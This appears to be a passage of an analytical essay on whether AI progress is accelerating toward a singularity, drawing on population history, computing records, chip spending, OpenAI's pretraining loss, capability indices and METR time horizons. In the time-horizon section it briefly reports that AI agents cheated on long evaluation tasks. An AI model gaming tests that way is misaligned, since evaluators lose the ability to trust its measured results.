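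Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research could still be dangerous, even though the growth curve keeps its shape, because a decade of progress at the human pace would take a year. If a government took two years to pass a law, the technology it set out to regulate would meanwhile advance by twenty years of progress at the human pace. AI capabilities might also advance faster than research on making them safe, and bigger jumps between models would give researchers less chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful ones.

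He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and the later stage in which it learns by trial and error. The reports would show whether rounds were getting shorter, but regulators would also need to know how much each round achieved.

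## Has the fractional rate of progress risen in the past?

If better tools outweighed harder problems for long periods in the past, the fractional rate should have risen, and long records should show it. In his 2018 post for Princeton CITP, Felten wrote that there is "virtually nothing in the natural or human world that grows super-exponentially". Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, writing that world output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over longer periods. Population growth, for example, rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, and then 1%.

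### A million years of population growth

The population estimates for the past million years in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) support Christiano. The table gives some of them, with the average growth until the next estimate.

| Start of period | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |
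| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 6.7% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.71% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

Between the first period and the 1960s, population grew 24,000-fold and its growth rate rose nearly 7,000-fold. But population did not grow in the thirteenth century, the time of the Mongol invasions, and it fell in the fourteenth because of the Black Death.

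If the growth rate were exactly proportional to population (the case r = 2), the last column would show the same number in every row. The number varies a lot in the early periods, where the estimates rest on archaeology. From 1000 to 1960 it stays between about 0.5% and 0.7%, apart from setbacks that the table leaves out.

Three engineers at the University of Illinois had already proposed a law of this kind. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, noted that most animal populations grow more slowly as they get crowded, because their members compete for food. People can communicate and work together, so a larger population might improve everyone's living conditions. The engineers therefore let the growth rate rise with a power of the population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. With N people in year t, they found

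N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

This is hyperbolic growth with r = 2.01. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. At any date, the population should double in half the time left before the singularity, so in 1960 it should have taken about 34 years. (The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its own formula gives 0.50.)

The formula becomes infinite on 13 November 2026, the day and month of von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said the exact day was a joke (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The fit had a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 years.

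Von Foerster and colleagues calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence available in their time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. But the formula fails for the distant past, where it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

### How the rise ended

Population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out. The table compares the formula with the figures that Kremer used.

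| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Growth per year over the next decade, formula | Growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | – | – |

The growth rate fell below the formula's curve in the 1970s, and the population itself followed some twenty years later. Nobody looking only at the number of people would have noticed a problem before 1990. In 1987, when the growth rate had been too low for about a decade, Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in Science. This lag may explain why writers disagree about when the formula failed. Sandberg puts the break at 1970, while the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula only began to lose accuracy around 1993. Anyone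 watching for a singularity should therefore track g as well as x.

The formula gives a population of 8 billion in 2003 and about 200 billion at the start of 2026. The real population passed 8 billion only recently. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the paper discussed lower fertility. It called for a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", and calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half to keep the population constant. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the singularity to arrive.

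### Why population growth sped up, and why it stopped

The engineers assumed that growth would rise with population, whereas Kremer derived this from an economic model. Suppose each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can eventually use the invention. Twice as many people then improve technology at twice the percentage rate. Suppose also that technology limits population, because people have more children whenever income rises above subsistence, until the extra mouths bring it back down. The amount of land is fixed, so output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is below 1. Income per person is A·p^(α−1), and keeping it constant means that p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, 1% better technology supports about 3% more people. Population therefore grows at three times the rate of technology, which is itself proportional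 to population:

dp/dt = c·p²,

where c is a constant. This has r = 2 and a singularity.

The model still produces a singularity even if inventing gets much harder. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, which corresponds to a difficulty exponent β of 1 in the equation for chipmaking, the fractional growth rate of population is proportional to p^(2/3), so r is still 1.67. Growth keeps accelerating because each 1% gain in technology adds 3% to the number of potential inventors, which more than offsets the added difficulty. Faster computers have had no comparable effect on the number of chip engineers.

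Kremer tested the model on 37 periods up to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster, and the data were strongly inconsistent with a growth rate unrelated to population. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimate more than doubled, to 1.11 points, when he used 11 evenly spaced periods instead of all 37.

Time series can't rule out that something else made both population and technology accelerate. Kremer therefore also compared regions that had no contact with one another for most of history. Those with more land, and so larger initial populations, later had faster growth in technology and population. This is better evidence that more people produced more inventions, though there are few such regions.

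A fuller version of the model explains why growth slowed. People can't multiply infinitely fast, so technology eventually improves faster than population grows, and income per person rises. Once people are rich enough, they have fewer children. This breaks the loop, because better technology no longer leads to more people, well before food or space runs out. Sandberg describes a variant that keeps the square law but limits how fast people can reproduce. It has no singularity and puts the turning point of population growth at about 2000.

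In *1960*, Alexander (2019) concludes that economic growth no longer produces more researchers, as it did when population responded to technology. He suggests that AI might restore this feedback loop if it could turn money into researchers.

### The world economy

Long-run estimates of world output show much the same pattern as population, but they add less evidence than they seem to. *Estimating World GDP* (DeLong 1998) took population figures from Kremer, and one of its two methods for the years before 1820 also inferred income per person from population growth. An acceleration in the population series will therefore tend to appear in the output series.

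Income per person is a separate check for recent centuries. Kremer notes that its growth rate rose fourfold over the nineteenth century, from 0.5% to 2% a year, but certainly did not rise above 3.5% in the twentieth. The fractional rate nearly levelled off after the nineteenth century.

Hanson proposed that the economy jumped from one exponential to another rather than accelerating steadily. Sandberg reports that Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three modes of growth, which correspond to hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. These three modes fitted the estimates better than a hyperbola did.

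A series of jumps can still produce a singularity. According to Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, Hanson's analysis has growth speeding up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry, and the modern economy doubling about every 15 years. If every era lasted for the same number of doublings and grew 60 times as fast as the last, each would be a sixtieth as long as the one before, and all future eras together would take less than 2% as long as the present one. In the essay, the jumps instead shrink from 250-fold to 60-fold to 15-fold, and eventually to 1. The next jump would then cut the doubling time to about a year, and no singularity would follow. Two past jumps are too few to show which pattern is right.

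### A century of computing records

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) is the most careful long-run test for technology itself. It uses data that Koh and Magee collected on storing, sending and calculating with information. For each of these three tasks, one series measures performance, such as calculations per second, and another measures performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, and the calculation data from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

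The team kept only record performances, those that beat all earlier results. This avoids collecting data on every ordinary machine, and it follows the best technology even when one kind of machine replaces another.

Koh and Magee had assumed exponential growth and fitted straight lines to the logarithms of the data. Nagy and colleagues found that the trends were curved and that neighbouring points tended to miss the line in the same direction. They therefore used a model that allows for correlated errors, and replaced the straight line with a family of curves equivalent to dx/dt = k·x^r. Exponential growth is the special case r = 1, so they could estimate from the data whether r was higher or lower than 1.

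In all six series, r was above 1 by a statistically significant amount, so doubling times had shortened. With r = 1.1, for example, the doubling time falls by a year about every fourteen years until it reaches zero at the singularity. The team calculated a singularity date for each series, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be meaningful.

They then tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a curve made of two ordinary exponentials, with a break at whatever date fitted best. They compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit but penalises extra adjustable numbers, since a more flexible curve will always fit at least as well. The two-stage curve scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences between these three curves were too small to show which was right, but the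 single exponential clearly failed.

Felten's "virtually nothing" was therefore too strong, at least for computing up to the early 2000s. But the result provides little evidence about a literal singularity, because two of the three remaining curves stay finite at every date.

Nagy and colleagues also suggested a reason for the hyperbola. In their model, an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives only when the last one is complete. The date of the last advance can follow three kinds of statistical pattern, which under their assumptions about cost lead to hyperbolic, exponential or slower growth. The hyperbola appears when every advance is certain to be complete by some final date, which is the singularity, but the model doesn't explain why there should be such a date.

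### When one break looks like steady acceleration

Past data may not distinguish these curves. Suppose a technology doubles every ten years from 1900 to 1950 and every five years after that. By 2000 it has improved about 33,000-fold. A hyperbola with r = 1.14 can match it exactly in 1900, 1950 and 2000, and is never off by more than a factor of 2.3 in between, so with scattered data it would be easy to mistake one curve for the other. But as the technology continues to double every five years, the hyperbola is about 110 times too high by 2020 and becomes infinite at the end of 2030.

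Real computing may have had such a break. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Nagy and colleagues cite, found a major change in the trend around the Second World War. Nagy and colleagues did not treat the break dates in their own fits as the dates of technological revolutions. They also expected the two-stage curve to forecast poorly, because a technology that has changed pace once can do so again.

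Fits to lists of historical turning points are weaker still. In one of Sandberg's two examples, Gerald Hawkins fitted an equation to five "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking, and it converged on the year 2053. In the other, Theodore Modis collected evolutionary milestones and found an S-curve that was about halfway to its ceiling. Kurzweil used the same milestones to derive his doubling of the pace of change every decade. People also remember recent events better, so recent turning points tend to crowd together on any such list.

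New data are a better test than another fitted curve. Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* extended some of the Koh and Magee series a few years after the study by Nagy and colleagues. Calculations per dollar were still rising exponentially, but other measures had slowed. The capacity of memory chips (DRAM) had doubled every 18 months for two decades. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and then it took the four years from 2006 to 2010 to double again. Clock speed had stopped improving exponentially in 2004, with the end of Dennard scaling. Progress in hard drives slowed because floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in 2011, and prices had barely fallen since.

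### Chips today, and how many of them people buy

The computing power that AI companies use is growing much faster than Moore's law. That growth comes from both better chips and larger purchases, and only better chips count as an improvement in technology.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per unit of energy, graphics chips | 1.29-fold | 2.7 years |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips | 1.35-fold | 2.3 years |
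| Performance per chip, leading AI supercomputers | about 1.6-fold | 1.6 years |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |

Energy efficiency doubled every 1.57 years up to 2009 and now improves more slowly, although the older figure covers computers in general. Performance per dollar improves slightly more slowly than Moore's law, according to the Epoch AI estimate used earlier for training runs.

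The figure for performance per chip comes from an Epoch AI study of the largest AI supercomputers. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* reports that their performance grew 2.5-fold a year while their number of chips grew 1.6-fold, so performance per chip grew about 1.6-fold a year. Performance per chip grew faster than performance per dollar or per watt because newer chips also cost more and draw more power.

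Google's AI chips, the TPUs, show the same division over a shorter period. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful. Broadcom had shifted to a more powerful model, so it would be wrong to expect the same gain every quarter.

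Raw arithmetic speed can understate how much work a newer chip does. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of raw computing power therefore rose about 1.8-fold, but one year of data can't show whether the rate of improvement is rising.

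Sales of computing power have a longer record, and their growth has slowed. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, put this growth at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. As a continuous rate, g fell from about 1.8 to 0.9 a year. The 2023 figure reflects a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its newest chips, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

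The total stock of AI computing power is growing more slowly too. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock had grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 rush. The 2.6-fold growth in Li's comparison implies a doubling time of nearly nine months.

Spending accounts for most of this growth. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing rises about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year, buyers must spend about 85% more each year for sales of computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold annually.

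## Is AI progress accelerating now, and on what measure?

Growth in spending and chips shows how much companies put into AI, but not how fast their models improve. Estimates of that speed depend on how one measures a model's abilities, and the main measures give different results for 2026. One shows OpenAI's progress suddenly becoming seven times as fast, while two indices that combine many tests show no such jump.

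### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. The model's loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

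In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose by 2.2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

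Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, give reason to expect a slowdown instead. In these formulas, multiplying computing power by a fixed factor removes a fixed percentage of the remaining avoidable loss, so each multiplication removes less than the last.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses several doubts about the data. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have made the first line too flat by hiding some early progress. But GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the change can't explain a break in 2026.

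*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems after two years of failing to scale up, and then caught up quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

The fitted lines allow a rough check. Loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years before the break and about 0.12 in the nine months after it, an average of about 0.05 a year over the whole period. If OpenAI was only catching up, the slope should soon drop back towards that average. It had not done so by November. Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and an unreleased internal model that METR left out of its fit. But one extra model is weak evidence, and gw's explanation is still a good one.

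### What loss leaves out

After pretraining, companies train their models further, largely through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and pointed out that loss doesn't depend on this second stage. Loss can therefore miss large differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

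A capability score of this kind combines many tests because models soon solve nearly everything in any single test, which makes long-run comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so that two models can share a scale without having taken the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method.

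Epoch AI found that the best score on the index grew 90% faster from April 2024 onwards than before. The pace has looked steady since then. Epoch AI's record scores rose from 144.6 in March 2025 to 150.0 in August 2025 and 158.6 in March 2026, about 15 points a year in both periods. At that pace, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals a year and a half of progress, with almost no change in loss.

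The same pattern appears in models whose weights anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models built on base models with equal loss. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). About half of the progress in these models therefore came from something other than better prediction, although the leading companies' closed models may differ.

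METR's latest capability update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), uses METR's own index, the MCI. A Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), describes a METR note of 5 December on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while the ECI and the MCI stayed on theirs. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gains a lot from writing a long chain of reasoning can score well despite a mediocre loss, and the reverse can also happen.

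### Task time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the model usually takes much less. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate declines as tasks get longer.

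In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks. Its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2019, when the record starts, stayed at about 196 days. Its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because the tasks had changed. Horizons grow about sevenfold a year at a doubling time of 131 days, compared with 3.6-fold at 196 days. By October, the estimate for the period since 2023 was about 129 days, with a range of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

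The latest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. After correcting an error, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Understanding AI gives the confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at the current pace. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to locate its limit. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes.

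Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It has published no horizon for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress sped up at the time of the break in OpenAI's loss.

| Measure | Change in pace | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | 7.1 times as fast | February 2026 |
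| Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times as fast | April 2024 |
| METR time horizon, analysed by Epoch AI | 1.4 times as fast | October 2024 |
| WeirdML V2, a test of unusual programming tasks | no change | – |

Epoch AI suggests a possible reason for the result in the last row. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on those conditions. The acceleration of 2024 may therefore have been strongest on the kinds of tasks that companies trained for.

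### What caused the speed-ups?

More computing power, better training methods and AI's help with research could each make progress faster, but only AI's help with research is the feedback that a singularity needs.

Training methods are the most likely cause of the 2024 break, which coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Pretraining methods had also been improving for years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

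The best evidence that AI itself contributed concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) reports METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, and that METR guesses AI was the main reason. The computing power used for training had not begun growing faster.

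Davidson argues that this should make even a sceptic think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely. If AI didn't provide much extra research labour, the existing labour must have become more productive, which would also support that conclusion. He acknowledges that other inputs, such as staff or computing power for experiments, might have grown faster too, in which case the argument wouldn't hold.

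Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks much of the acceleration came from more computing power for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test their ideas on. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 times research computing power^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both doubles its speed. METR credited AI with 80% of the acceleration, and Tadepalli's correction brings this below half. The extra chips may still be an indirect result of better AI, but this part of the feedback loop can continue only while the company keeps finding more money and chips.

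A later comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, raises another doubt by comparing when individual companies' ECI scores began to rise faster. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Neither company shows a second such jump. People credit coding agents with Anthropic's acceleration, but nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

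If a new training method is the cause, each company's pace should rise once and then stay constant. If AI's own help is the cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and at every company that has good agents. The record ECI scores from March 2025 to March 2026, all set by OpenAI and Google, rose at a constant pace while coding agents were improving quickly. That favours nostalgebraist's explanation for those two companies, but the scores end just after the break in OpenAI's loss.

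### Is chess progress linear or exponential?

All these comparisons assume that a straight line on the chosen scale means steady progress. Felten made this assumption in 2018 when he used chess as evidence against a singularity. The resources behind chess programs had grown exponentially, but their Elo ratings had risen only linearly.

Ord answers arguments of this kind by pointing out that a player's Elo rating is a logarithm of their strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other. A difference of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, and every 120 points doubles the odds. If a program gains 60 points a year, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent double every two years, as fast as Moore's law. Ord thinks it is unclear whether the linear or the exponential description is better.

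Felten's conclusion about self-improvement also depends on how much faster a better system does research. Suppose an AI's rating is the logarithm of the resources behind it, x, as in chess, and that its research makes those resources grow. If research speed is proportional to the rating, then dx/dt = k·x·log x, which gives double exponential growth but no singularity. If it is proportional to the odds of winning, and so to x, then dx/dt = k·x², which gives a singularity. The straight line in Felten's chess data is compatible with either case.

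The same ambiguity affects general measures of AI. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that none of them has a good vertical axis. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating everywhere on the thermometer, but ten points on a benchmark may be a small step at one end of the scale and a huge one at the other. Without equal units, Lewis argues, people can't tell whether AI is improving exponentially or stalling. This objection is right about the shape of a curve, but it has less force against a sudden change of slope like the one in OpenAI's loss, because a smooth change of scale can't create a sharp corner in a line.

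### Measures that hide or create a singularity

Some conclusions still hold when the scale changes. A singularity remains on a logarithmic scale but can disappear on a bounded measure, such as a percentage. In the table, x is the odds that a system succeeds at some task, so its probability of success is x/(1 + x).

| Odds, x | Logarithm of the odds | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| e^t, exponential | a straight line | approaches 100% but never reaches it |
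| exp(0.05t²), super-exponential | a parabola | approaches 100% but never reaches it |
| 1/(t* − t), infinite at t* | infinite at t* | reaches 100% at t* |

In the last row, the probability rises smoothly to 100%, and anyone who watched only the percentage would think the system had mastered the task.

The same step in reverse can create a singularity out of ordinary progress. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. Suppose a system fails on 10% of its steps, or once every 10 steps on average, and engineers reduce the failure rate by one percentage point a year. The system fails once every 20 steps after five years and once every 100 steps after nine, and after ten years it no longer fails. The mean time between failures after t years is 100/(10 − t) steps, which is a hyperbola, although reliability has only risen from 90% to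 100%. If the engineers halve the failure rate every year instead, the mean time doubles every year and never becomes infinite.

Time horizons can behave in the same way. In a simple model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. A 12-hour horizon then corresponds to a 5.6% chance of failure per hour, and a 24-hour horizon to 2.8%. If the failure rate fell in a straight line to zero over a year, the horizon would double in the first six months, double again in the next three, and be infinite at the end of the year. Real failures are less random than this. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its limit, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the model, because an agent with finite abilities would still have an infinite time horizon if it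 could complete every task people can, however long.

METR fitted several curves to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. If a hyperbola fitted later data better, that would be important evidence about what agents can do, but it would not show that AI was improving itself without limit.

Loss needs similar care because it has a floor. Programmers choose names and comments partly at random, so even the best possible model could not predict every token of a program and would have some loss left. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists the unknown floor among the difficulties with using loss as a limit on AI development.

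The position of the floor doesn't affect METR's factor of 7.1, because subtracting a constant from every reading leaves the slopes unchanged. But it does affect how much progress a given fall in loss represents. In an invented example, loss falls from 0.50 to 0.40 in one year and to 0.30 in the next, and halving the distance to the floor takes 100 times as much computing power if methods don't change.

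| Floor | Computing power needed for the first fall | For the second fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 times as much | 6.8 times as much |
| 0.25 | 30 times as much | 1,500 times as much |

The loss falls by the same amount each year, but the equivalent growth in computing power is far greater in the second year, especially if the floor is at 0.25. With a floor of 0.30, no finite amount of computing power would produce the second fall. A steady fall in loss can therefore reflect rapidly accelerating progress, but the fall has to slow before the loss reaches the floor. OpenAI's record alone isn't enough to tell how close that slowdown is.

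### Checkable and open-ended tasks

Most tests of AI use tasks that a program can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of task. Rapid gains on these tests may be weak evidence of progress on other work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how fast AI has effects.

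METR has found evidence of a gap. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* tested whether the maintainers of software projects would accept code that AI agents had written for a popular programming test. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic checks. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

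Whether the gap is growing is harder to establish. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, with horizons at different levels. If two horizons double at the same pace, the lower one follows the higher one with a constant delay. But most of the tasks in these fields had clear answers, so they only partly test whether the gap is growing. The study of rejected code covers a single point in time, so it can't show a trend, and METR cautions that better instructions or human feedback might have made more of the code acceptable.

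OpenAI's falling loss is also some evidence against the idea that AI improves only where a program can check the answer. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting whatever people wrote, including the parts with no correct answer, rather than for solving tasks. But OpenAI measured the loss on code, and predicting code is very different from, say, judging whether a research project is worth starting.

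Even with good data on both kinds of task, whether the gap between them is growing would again depend on the choice of scale. If AI's success rate rose from 50% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 40% on open-ended ones, the difference would grow from 40 percentage points to 50, but the ratio would fall from 5 to 2.25.

For the feedback loop, the gap matters most inside AI research. Making a training program run faster is easy to check, because an agent can time the result. It is much harder to check a choice of which of a hundred ideas to run for a month on a large cluster, and a poor choice ties up the chips that limit how fast research can go. Scores on the first kind of work could therefore rise fast while the pace of research increases much less.
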